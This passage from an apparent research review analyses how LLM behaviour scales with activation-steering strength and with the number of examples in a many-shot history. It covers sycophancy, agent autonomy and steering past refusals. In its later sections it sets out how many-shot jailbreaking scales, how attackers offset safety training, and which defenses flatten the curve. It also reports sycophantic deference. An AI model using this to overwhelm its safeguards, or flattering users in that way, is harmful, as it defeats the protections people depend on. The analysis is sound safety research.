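new p(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

Here M(z) is the token's average log probability after contexts that show the concept, minus its average after contexts that do not. For any two tokens y and z the denominator cancels, which leaves

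log(new p(y) / new p(z)) = log(p(y) / p(z)) + α(M(y) − M(z))

The log ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exactly linear in the steering strength, but the probability of a single token is nonlinear and need not keep rising as the strength increases. Suppose the next word can be neutral (M = 0), mildly cruel (M = 1) or extremely cruel (M = 2).

| Strength α | Neutral word | Mild word | Extreme word |
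|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 2% | 98% |

The log ratio of the mild word's probability to the neutral word's rises by exactly 2 with each row, but the mild word's probability peaks at about 32% and then falls almost to zero. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and steering keeps raising that average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw this rise and fall in eleven real models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. Most of the tokens they tracked peaked and declined, while a few kept rising and came to dominate.

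The prediction is weaker for most behaviors because they cover many tokens. In the same model, the log odds of producing any word in a set rise at a rate equal to the average M inside the set minus the average M outside it, and both averages change with steering strength. For cruel words of either kind in the table, the slope is 1.1 at zero strength and approaches 2 as the extreme word accounts for more of their combined probability. The log odds rise throughout, but the curve bends upward.

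Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's probability always rises with α, and they describe its path as sigmoidal. But the sigmoid in their theorem is a function of a stretched version of α, and the stretching differs between contexts. Any rising probability can be written this way, so the theorem guarantees that the probability rises with α but not that it follows a sigmoid in α itself.

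The model also predicts how much steering increases cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts ordinary text. Near zero, the increase is proportional to α² rather than α. Halving a small α therefore halves the shift in log odds but cuts the increase in cross-entropy to a quarter. On a million tokens of web text, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the expected U-shaped curve around zero in all the language models they tested.

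### What a deep network changes

The derivation fails for real models in at least three places, one of which is normalization. A transformer rescales the vector to a standard size before each block and again before computing the logits. If a steering vector added at the final layer is perpendicular to h and r times as long, its contribution after rescaling is proportional to r/√(1 + r²). This is nearly linear for small r but then levels off. A vector as long as h has 71% of the greatest possible effect, and one three times as long has 95%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove more generally that as α grows, the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector, so the model's output distribution becomes the same whatever the user asked.

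The layers above the point of steering are nonlinear too. Write the log odds as a smooth function f(h) of the activation. For a small push,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α(∇f(h)·v)

where ∇f(h) is the gradient of f at h. Almost any model will therefore show a linear response to a small enough dose, and finding one is weak evidence that it represents a trait linearly. The gradient also depends on h, so each prompt can have its own slope, and nothing prevents some slopes from being negative.

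Finally, a large push produces activations unlike any the later layers processed in training. How those layers respond has to be tested, and they sometimes keep working under much larger pushes than one might expect.

### Straight lines, sigmoids and humps

In some experiments, behavior changes almost linearly with steering strength. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for five moral concerns. A straight line fit the response to steering with an R² of at least 0.90 for all five concerns, and above 0.97 for care, fairness and sanctity.

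However, an R² that high doesn't show whether the probability or the log odds is linear in the dose. For example, if the probability follows a perfect sigmoid from 12% to 88% over five evenly spaced doses, the log odds are exactly linear in the dose, but a straight line through the probabilities also has an R² of 0.99. To tell the two apart, an experiment needs doses that reach the flat ends of the curve, where models start to break down.

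The measured effect of steering strength depends heavily on the judge. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered their models toward 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and lying, and asked a judge model whether each answer expressed the concept. The curves of concept expression against steering strength were mostly sigmoidal, though less cleanly for lying than for joy, and less so when they steered early layers. Some curves dipped partway up. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for evil spiked early and then dipped. They traced the spike to the judge, which had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of the spike.

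Their standard prompt told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, instead had GPT-4.1 score how well each answer from a steered Llama 3.1 8B showed the trait, using a separate rubric for each of 50 behaviors. They tried strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores rose at low strengths, peaked, and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. The two findings are compatible because an answer that repeats "horrifying, murderous, deadly" has a high rate of evil words but may still score poorly as a portrayal of an evil character.

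### Agents that act, freeze or break

An agent's behavior can be measured without a judge by counting its actions. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B along directions for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. Rather than use persona vectors, Yap trained linear probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and then converted the probe weights into directions in activation space. The model worked through 50 scenarios under each of 36 conditions, with tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user a question.

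The five traits showed three kinds of response:

- For autonomy, the effect rose and then collapsed. At strength 2, questions to the user fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario, and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. Strength 3 had about the same effect, and above 5 the model made no tool calls at all. Deference followed a similar curve over a narrower range.
- Eagerness to use tools got worse before it got better. The share of scenarios with no tool call was 38% without steering, 58% at strength 2 and 26% at strength 3, where the model averaged 4.26 calls, nearly all of them web searches.
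- Along the directions for persistence and risk-taking, the model asked fewer questions but did nothing in their place, and higher strengths only suppressed more.

None of these results looks like a steady response to steering strength, but they are weaker evidence against one than they seem. The main comparison has only three nonzero strengths (1, 2 and 3), too few to distinguish a sudden transition from a steep but smooth curve. The counts also reflect both the model's tendency to call tools and its ability to do so. A steered model that can no longer format a tool call makes none, however strong its tendency to call tools, and Yap attributes the dip at strength 2 to this sort of instability. At strength 3, the added steering vector was 12.8 times the typical size of the model's activations, far outside the range where a linear approximation is justified. Surprisingly, the model still made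 tool calls in 74% of scenarios.

All five directions mostly changed whether the model acted by itself or waited for the user, which is a more serious problem for setting a separate dose for each trait. Steering toward deference made the model ask the user fewer questions, even though Yap's measure of deference counts those questions.

Steering autonomy at every position had a large effect, but when Yap applied the same strength only while the model was writing, and not while it processed the prompt, there was no detectable effect. Yap concludes that processing the prompt determines whether the model asks or acts. With 50 scenarios per condition, the test could have missed a modest effect. The model mixes ordinary attention with layers that carry a running summary forward, so the result may not apply to standard transformers.

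### Sycophancy, measured on the right scale

The theory predicts a straight line for the log ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used this ratio to measure sycophancy in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. Each of their 300 philosophical questions stated the user's opinion and offered two answers, one of which agreed with that opinion. They recorded the log probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other, with the answers in both orders.

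Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B were steered with role vectors from Lu and colleagues' library. Each vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its default assistant. Although these vectors weren't built to target sycophancy, three critical roles (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge) reduced it on average 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen.

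Stronger steering toward the critical roles reduced sycophancy more, up to the strength the researchers selected in tuning (2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen). Over the full range of positive and negative strengths, the curves did not always move in one direction, and at ±500 some Qwen conditions collapsed into repetition. The claim that stronger steering produces a larger effect therefore fails at the extremes, even on the scale most favorable to it. Within the usable range, the evidence supports a consistent direction of change but not a constant slope.

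Kelkar and colleagues' control experiment, which steered with ten random vectors, is a sharper test of linearity. If the response were linear, reversing a vector would reverse its effect. In Qwen, however, the random vectors lowered the sycophancy measure by an average of 0.76 at strength +200 and 1.10 at −200. A linear term cannot explain a drop at both strengths. Any large disturbance probably weakens whatever preference the model has, and Qwen began with a strong one, choosing the agreeing answer 84% of the time.

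Judging from the reported spread, the critical roles lowered Qwen's measure by about 1.7 to 2.3, and random vectors of the same size achieved a third to nearly half of that effect. In Gemma, the random vectors lowered the measure by only 0.15, so most of the roles' effect seems to depend on the direction.

Steering toward roles with agreeable names (peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator) barely raised sycophancy in Gemma. The test was inconclusive in Qwen because sycophancy had little room to rise and the pacifist vector broke the model at the strength chosen for it.

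### One direction in chat and in agents

Researchers usually choose a steering strength in single-turn chat, but the model may then run as an agent, with tool descriptions, format instructions and many turns of context. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) tested whether the change in steering's effect can be described by a single gain, which is the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. Pinto measured whole dose-response curves in both settings for eight combinations of model and task, covering six models. Some runs steered the model past its refusals ("bypass") and others steered it the opposite way ("induce").

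Whether the agent setting strengthens or weakens steering depends on the steering strength. In all five combinations that Pinto could score, the gain was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. It ran from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 10.05 down to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B in the induce runs.

This rules out a fixed gain on the probability scale, but it doesn't by itself refute the dose claim. Suppose the log odds are α − 2 in chat and α − 3 in an agent, so each unit of steering adds 1 to the log odds in both. At strength 2, the behavior rises by 38 percentage points in chat and 22 in the agent, a gain of 0.58. At strength 8, it rises by 88 points in chat and 95 in the agent, a gain of 1.08, because both rates are now near 100% and the agent's started lower.

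Pinto's alternative measure fits this picture. It is the dose at which each fitted curve reaches its midpoint.

| Model and task | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 |

The units differ between models, so values can be compared only within a row. Llama needed more steering as an agent, Qwen2.5-3B needed about the same, and the others needed less. The fitted upper limits of the curves in the two settings agreed to within about 0.01. Shifting and stretching the curve along the dose axis described the change of setting better than rescaling its height in all five cases, or in four of five after Pinto excluded doses too high to trust.

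Pinto's further tests count against a constant slope in log odds. If the agent setting only shifted the starting log odds, the two curves would have the same shape, but their shapes differed in three of the five cases. The logistic curve Pinto chose in advance fit best in only one case.

One excluded combination shows how fitting a smooth curve can mislead when the response rises and then falls. In OLMo-2-7B's induce runs as an agent, the response rose to 0.995 at dose 30 but fell to about zero by dose 43, after the outputs had broken down. The fit placed the midpoint on the falling side, at dose 37, compared with 17 in chat. This produced the study's largest apparent shift toward needing more steering as an agent.

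### A straight average over divided prompts

All these curves average over prompts, but the derivation predicts the same slope for each prompt. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) tested this prediction on 40 datasets and found that steering often moved individual examples in the wrong direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-answer questions. In one set, on preferring immediate rewards, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week.

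For each behavior, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other questions. The outcome is the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer, which equals the log odds when those two are the only options. Two summaries follow from it:

- The steerability slope. Average the logit difference over all questions at each of seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a straight line to the seven averages.
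- The anti-steerable fraction. At strength 1, count the share of questions on which steering lowers the logit difference, making the desired answer less likely relative to the other.

About a third of all questions were anti-steerable, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviors. Ceiling effects can't explain this because a logit difference has no upper limit, and sampling noise can't because Braun read the logits directly. But the share counts a tiny fall in the logit difference the same as a large one, so for a behavior that hardly responds to steering, a share near 50% may just mean that the effects are scattered around zero.

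The steerability slope cannot show how much questions differ in their response to steering. Suppose two-thirds of the questions gain 2 in log odds per unit of strength and the remaining third lose 1. The average then gains exactly 1 per unit, in a straight line with an R² of 1, although no question changes at that rate and a third of them move in the wrong direction. In general, if question i has log odds c_i + k_i·α at strength α, the average is a line whose slope is the mean of the k_i, regardless of their spread. Curved individual responses can also average out to a line. The slope is still used as a summary, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability in the same way.

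Using a better training set doesn't seem to make steering vectors reliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of prompt for building the vectors, some with instructions or worked examples. All seven had a positive effect on average but varied widely between samples, and none was clearly best. Braun's thesis adds that vectors built from different kinds of prompt for the same behavior could point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet steering succeeded and failed on much the same behaviors whichever kind was used. There was much less overlap in which individual questions the vectors moved the right way.

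Braun's explanation is that some behaviors have no single direction. Each training pair gives a difference vector, from the activation for one answer to the activation for the other, and the steering vector is the average of these. The average represents the differences well if they point the same way, but if they point in different directions, they partly cancel and the average is short.

Braun compared the typical length of the individual differences with the length of their average. The ratio was around 2 for the most steerable behaviors and more than 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences had the same length, the inverse of this ratio would be their average cosine similarity with the steering vector, so these figures correspond to about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even for the most steerable behaviors, the shared direction describes individual examples only moderately well. Lengths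 varied by similar proportions in steerable and unsteerable behaviors, which suggests that poor steerability comes more from differences in direction than from differences in length.

One response is to adjust the steering strength for each prompt. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that a fixed strength can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Before the model finishes its answer, the paper's method uses the model's hidden states to predict whether the steering attempt will succeed.

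### Which behaviors can be steered

Two studies appear to disagree about whether it is possible to predict which behaviors steering will work for. Bas and Novak tested whether a bigger difference between positive and negative examples gives better control. Across their 50 behaviors, the correlation between that difference and the steered model's trait score was −0.045. With 50 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.25, so a strong positive relation is unlikely.

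*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a different predictor, which Billa calls linear accessibility, was very strongly related to the effect of steering. To measure it, Billa applied the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to the activation at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct answer as the top-scoring token. Billa measured it for 24 families of simple concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, and steered the model toward one of them. The highest accessibility at any layer predicted the largest steering effect at any layer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

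The derivation at the start shows how both results can hold. Steering by v changes the log odds at a rate of w·v, which is the length of w times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. The size of the difference between examples gives only the length of v, and even a long v doesn't change the log odds if it is at right angles to w. Linear accessibility gives information about the angle, because it tests whether the concept already lies along directions that the output matrix turns into the right words.

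Billa's comparison with trained probes supports this interpretation. A probe could classify the concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Yap also found that a good probe fit did not guarantee a steering effect. The probes for risk-taking and eagerness to use tools fitted almost equally well, with R² of 0.795 and 0.792, but only steering along the tool-use direction increased the model's activity.

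The length of v could also have obscured the result Bas and Novak were looking for. They added each vector at the same set of strengths without rescaling it, so longer vectors produced larger shifts. Trait scores rose and then fell as the shift grew, so a longer vector would raise scores at low strengths and lower them at high ones, and the two effects could cancel.

Braun divided the distance between the average positive and negative activations, measured along the steering direction, by the standard deviation within the groups. Behaviors with a higher ratio had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. Spread matters because two groups whose averages are 10 apart can still overlap heavily if each is scattered over a range of 40, while groups only 4 apart are fully separate if every example lies within 1 of its group's average.

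| Study | Predictor | Measure of success | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak | Size of the difference between examples | Judge's trait score, steering at layer 15 | No relation across 50 behaviors |
| Braun | Difference relative to spread | Shift in logit difference, steering at layer 13 | Significant relation across 36 behaviors |
| Billa | Linear accessibility | Rise in a token's probability at the best layer | Strong relation across 24 concept families |

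The studies differ in how they measure success as much as in their predictors. Bas and Novak used the average trait score under steering rather than the change from the unsteered model, so a trait the model already shows looks easy to steer. Their behaviors also ranged from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. Billa's earlier set of concepts was similarly mixed, with different numbers of answers and formats, and the correlation across it was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Billa found the strong relation once every family had the same structure.

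The correlation is strong partly because it includes concepts with no accessibility, which don't respond to steering. Among families with accessibility above 0.1, it was still 0.84 or more in three models, but about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. Gender was one exception, with an accessibility of 0.50, yet steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa suggests that the probability, already about 0.4, had little room to rise. That explanation is hard to accept, because a sigmoid is close to its steepest at 0.4, and a rise of 0.012 there means the log odds moved by only 0.05.

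The predictor would need adapting for persona traits, because a sycophantic or malicious answer has no single correct first token. Billa proposes summing the probabilities of all tokens consistent with a concept, or repeating the measurement at each step of the answer, and reports an encouraging early result for refusal in a 1-billion-parameter model.

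## How behavior responds to the number of examples in the history

In a many-shot history, the dose is the number of shots, N. The hundredth shot may not have the same effect as the first, so researchers have fitted several functions of N to the resulting behavior. These functions look similar over the measured range but lead to very different predictions about long histories and defenses.

### The power law of 2024

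Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now old models. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, around 128 shots were enough to make all five give the unwanted answers. On harmful requests, 5 shots had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently led it to give harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at about 70,000 tokens.

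The researchers tracked the negative log-likelihood of the unwanted answer, −log p, which is zero when the model is certain to give that answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over questions, it fell as a power law in the number of shots:

average of −log p = C·N^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly extra shots take effect, and K is a floor. When K is zero, plotting the logarithm of the left side against log N gives a straight line with slope −α. The same formula also fit ordinary tasks such as trivia and commonsense questions, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is a harmful case of how models normally learn from examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer shots.

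The power law is a straight line on those axes, but its log odds are approximately linear in a dose of log N only once the unwanted answer is common. At that point, −log p is almost equal to 1 − p, the probability of any other answer. With K at zero, the log odds are then close to α·log N − log C, so every doubling of the history adds about the same amount. While the answer is still rare, the log odds are close to log p, which is −C·N^(−α) when K is zero, so successive doublings add different amounts.

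### A Bayesian law for the same curves

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different formula by treating the model as a learner that is unsure which task it faces. Suppose there are two candidates, a task in which the assistant misbehaves and the default one. They have prior probabilities ρ₊ and ρ₋, and an unwanted answer has probability P₊ under the first and P₋ under the second. After N such answers, Bayes' rule gives

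log odds of the misbehaving task = log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + k·N·log(P₊/P₋)

The constant k allows a shot to count for more or less than one update. The predicted chance of another unwanted answer is the average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the probabilities of the two tasks. Each shot adds the same amount to the log odds of the task, so the chance of the behavior rises along an S-shaped curve from near P₋ up to P₊. This is the simplest form of the dose claim, with N as the dose, although the floor P₋ and the ceiling P₊ make the log odds of the behavior level off at both ends.

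Arora and colleagues fitted this law and three rivals to seven Llama and Gemma chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tasks were two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of personality questions and a set of harmful requests. The average error, as a share of the mean probability, was 0.160 for a logistic curve in log N, 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.164 for a power law with an extra parameter and 0.168 for the plain power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Without its floor and ceiling, the logistic curve reduces to a dose law, log odds = α·log(N/N₀), where N₀ is the number of shots at which the behavior reaches 50%. Fitting whole curves evidently cannot show whether the log odds follow N or log N.

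A harder test is to predict from short histories, by fitting each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicting the rest. The Bayesian law had the lowest error on this test, at 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. However, the researchers used small transformers trained on text from a mixture of five artificial sources, which is the situation the Bayesian law assumes. Real chat data may not come from such a clean set of tasks.

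### What defenses change

A defense can lower the starting point, so that the behavior is rarer with no shots, or flatten the slope, so that each extra shot adds less. A lower starting point only delays the behavior, and the length of the delay depends on which formula is right. Under the Bayesian law, if each shot doubles the odds, an attacker can offset a thousandfold cut in the prior odds with ten more shots, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Under the power law, a higher C multiplies the number of shots needed, so with α = 0.5, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many.

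Anil and colleagues found that safety training mostly changed the starting point. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made harmful answers rarer with zero shots but did not lower the exponent. Training models specifically on benign replies to many-shot attacks had the same effect. That training used histories of up to ten shots, and the supervised version was tested with up to 30.

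Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. According to their fits, training the chat version lowered the prior for unsafe behaviors, but with enough shots the probability of the misbehaving task still rose to near certainty. In their small models, training could change more than the priors. Modest supervised fine-tuning mainly shifted the priors, but larger amounts also changed the probabilities of individual answers under each task. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed those probabilities too, and made all four formulas fit worse. The formula used to separate a curve into prior and knowledge fits real models no better than its rivals do, so the estimates for Llama are less certain than the observation that long histories still produced the misbehavior.

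Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found two defenses that did flatten it. One removes the special markers that separate speakers from any text the user supplies, so an attacker has to imitate them. The other fine-tunes the model on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some in which the assistant recovers after a history of bad behavior. The table gives the slope of the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood per doubling of the number of shots. A negative slope means that unwanted answers become more likely as the history grows.

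| Test set | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Removing the markers flattened the slope on all three sets of harmful questions. On insults, the slope stayed at −0.013, the same as the undefended model's. Fine-tuning brought the slope to zero or above on three of the four sets. The exception was the first set of harmful questions, which is odd because that set came from the same collection as the training examples.

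The conflict with the 2024 result may be smaller than it looks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on histories of up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults and tested on at most 48, within the lengths covered in training. Anil and colleagues tested at up to three times their longest training history. A model can learn to resist histories of familiar length but still be affected by longer ones, and a flat line up to 48 shots doesn't rule that out.

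Extrapolating from the remaining slope on the first set is uncertain. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to give harmful answers at about 256 shots, about four times what its context window can hold. But with their intercept of 0.10 and slope of −0.011 ± 0.002, the crossing point could be anywhere from about 200 to 2,200 shots. In practice, the level mattered more than the slope. With 48 shots, removing the markers eliminated jailbreaks on three of the four sets, even though three of the four slopes were still clearly negative.

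Changing the weights can flatten the curve too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned weights that models rely on for harmful answers, then varied the history from 0 to 256 shots. As the number of shots grew, harmfulness rose in two Qwen models but stayed almost flat in their pruned versions. The study scored whether each answer was harmful and addressed the request. Cruder measures can mistake a damaged model's output for a successful attack when it is gibberish or harmful text copied from the history.

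Flattening the slope may also weaken a model's legitimate learning from context. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) pruned a small set of weights that support deference to a user's false claims, and the pruned models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. Among unmodified models, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also accepted warranted suggestions from a credible source much less often (27% against 98%). These experiments used single claims rather than long histories, though, and Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task from examples alone.

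### Shots and steering in one formula

Bigelow and colleagues, in a preprint from November 2025 that they revised in March 2026, combined the number of shots with steering strength. Let c be the persona, c′ the model's default character and x the history. In terms of log odds, Bayes' rule is

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, b, which is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts. The second term is the evidence from the history, which the researchers worked out in three steps.

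1. Every answer in the history fits the persona and none fits the default character. If each mismatch lowers a character's log-likelihood by the same amount, the evidence for the persona grows in proportion to N.
2. Real models get less than that from each additional shot. Following the 2024 power law, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the loss on the n-th example is A·n^(−α) above its floor. Over N examples these losses total about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), which is an average of γN^(−α) per example, with γ = A/(1−α). They use this average as a discount on the evidence.
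3. N units of evidence multiplied by a discount of γN^(−α) give γN^(1−α).

Steering adds a constant to the log odds for each unit of strength if the readout is linear. With m for steering strength and a for the effect of one unit, the full formula is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of an answer that fits the persona is sigmoid(log odds). (One intermediate equation in the paper has the sign reversed, but the final formula is correct.) The persona becomes more likely than the default when the log odds pass zero, at a crossover point of

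N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, take b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, so that the evidence is half the square root of N.

| Shots | No steering | Steering adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 12% | 27% |
| 36 | 27% | 50% |
| 64 | 50% | 73% |
| 144 | 88% | 95% |

Without steering, the crossover comes at 64 shots. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds moves it to 36, and steering that subtracts 1 moves it to 100. Steering of the same size shifts the crossover by 28 shots in one direction and 36 in the other, even though the effects add exactly in log odds. Cutting the prior odds a thousandfold would move this crossover from 64 shots to about 476, whereas in the earlier example it added ten shots to what an attacker needed. Low prior odds are therefore a much better defense when the model discounts the evidence.

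### How well the formula fits

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of persona statements, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of the persona's Yes or No at 25 history lengths, from 0 to 128 shots, and 29 steering strengths. They sampled 100 histories at each length and averaged the results, which gave 725 average probabilities per persona. They then fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to these averages.

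On held-out data, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. Its predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. Other models gave similar results:

- In Qwen-2.5-7B the correlation was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.91 for the crossover points, and in Gemma-2-9B it was 0.97 for both.
- In Llama-3.1-70B the correlation for the probabilities was again 0.98, but the model adopted the personas after only a few examples.
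- For traits that models readily claim, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.
- In a task where the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, it was 0.96, and learning took many more shots.

In each round of testing, the researchers set aside two or three neighboring steering strengths, fitted the formula to all the others at every number of shots, and predicted the missing ones. This is good evidence that steering shifts the learning curve in a regular way. It doesn't show whether a fit to short histories predicts behavior after much longer ones, such as 1,000 shots, because the researchers didn't hold out any history lengths. Predicting the crossover for a new persona would also require new measurements, since all four constants are specific to one model and one set of statements.

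A high correlation is also easier to reach here than it may seem. The models adopted most of the personas after relatively few shots, so many of the 725 values are close to 100%, and almost any S-shaped curve that rises in the right place will match them. The researchers gave less weight to the crowded long-history values when fitting. Still, the correlation is weak evidence that N^(1−α) describes the rise better than log N would, and they reported no comparison with rival formulas.

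The response to steering was linear at strengths between −3 and 3 for the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Under much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer moved to 50%, even after very long histories, whereas the formula would predict a probability near 100% in one direction and near zero in the other.

### Where the formulas separate

At large N, the belief-dynamics formula (the one with both steering and shots) and the power law make different predictions. Under the belief-dynamics formula, the remaining chance of an answer that doesn't fit the persona is about

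exp(−b − γN^(1−α))

without steering. For any α below 1, this shrinks faster than any power of N. The next table continues the earlier example and compares it with a power law, with K = 0, that passes through the same values at 144 and 256 shots.

| Shots | Remaining error, belief dynamics | Remaining error, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 12% | 12% |
| 256 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 576 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
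| 1,024 | 0.0006% | 0.017% |

At 1,024 shots the predictions differ by a factor of about 27, but both round to 100% for the persona's answer. Measuring fit by the correlation between probabilities would therefore hardly distinguish them.

The difference also shows that the derivation is inconsistent at large N. Its second step assumes that the loss on each example falls as a power law, but the final formula implies that the loss eventually falls much faster. The square-root-like growth of evidence is best regarded as a convenient fit to the data, not a consequence of Bayes' rule.

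Averaging over questions could explain why both formulas fit real curves. Suppose each question's error falls as exp(−γx), where x = N^(1−α), and γ varies between questions according to an exponential distribution with mean g. The average error is then 1/(1 + gx), which is a power law at large N, although no single question follows one. As N grows, a few questions on which the model learns slowly account for most of the average error. Anil and colleagues averaged −log p, which gives great weight to questions where the unwanted answer is still unlikely, while Bigelow and colleagues averaged p.

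To tell the formulas apart, researchers would need the log odds for each question separately, at shot counts far beyond the crossover. They could fit both formulas to the first 128 shots and test them at several hundred or a few thousand. Plotting the logarithm of the remaining error against log N should give a straight line if the power law holds and a curve that bends steadily downward under belief dynamics. The answers would have to be short enough to read their probabilities from the logits, since measuring an error of 0.01% by sampling would take too many samples. Researchers would also need to check the statements carefully, because if 1% were mislabeled, the average error would level off near 1% and both formulas would seem to fail.

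### What one shot is worth

Averaging across questions can hide the size of the effect as well as the tail. If b in the earlier example is −6 for half the questions and −2 for the other half, the average still reaches 50% at 64 shots, but it is 26% at 16 shots and 74% at 144, instead of 12% and 88%. A fit to these averages gives an effect of √N on the log odds about half as large as the effect for each individual question.

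The choice of examples makes a large difference even when their number is fixed. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed a model eight pieces of bad advice about finance or extreme sports and measured how often it then gave misaligned answers to 64 mostly unrelated questions. The advice appeared either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the documents had almost no effect (under 1%), while the assistant's answers raised the rate of misaligned answers above the document condition by 30.0 points for finance and 31.6 for sports. Across ten different sets of eight examples, this gap ranged from 11 to 41 points for finance and from 20 to 44 for sports.

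The documents had the same wording as the assistant's answers, so the model's response depended on whether the text looked like behavior to continue. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to continue the documents' style, misaligned answers to the finance version rose from 0% to 68%. Several other frontier and open-weight models showed no gap between the two presentations. In the dose claim, γ, and perhaps b, therefore depends on how the examples are presented as well as on the model. Liu and colleagues tested only one number of examples, so their results can't separate the two constants. Anil and colleagues found that changing the dialogue format shifted the power law's starting level but left its exponent about the same. However, all their formats presented the examples as exchanges to continue.

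The topic of the examples also matters. In the 2024 experiments, a history containing only discriminatory answers did not make Claude 2.0 more willing to help with deception at any number of answers tested. Counting those answers as examples of deception would greatly overstate the history's effect on deception.

The belief-dynamics formula also assumes only two characters, the persona and everything else. This suits a Yes-or-No questionnaire better than open-ended conversation, where a history might push a model toward several characters at once. The scrambled-label task had three answers, but the steering ran along a single line between the normal labels and the scrambled ones, so it didn't really test a choice among several concepts.

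### What happens to the activations

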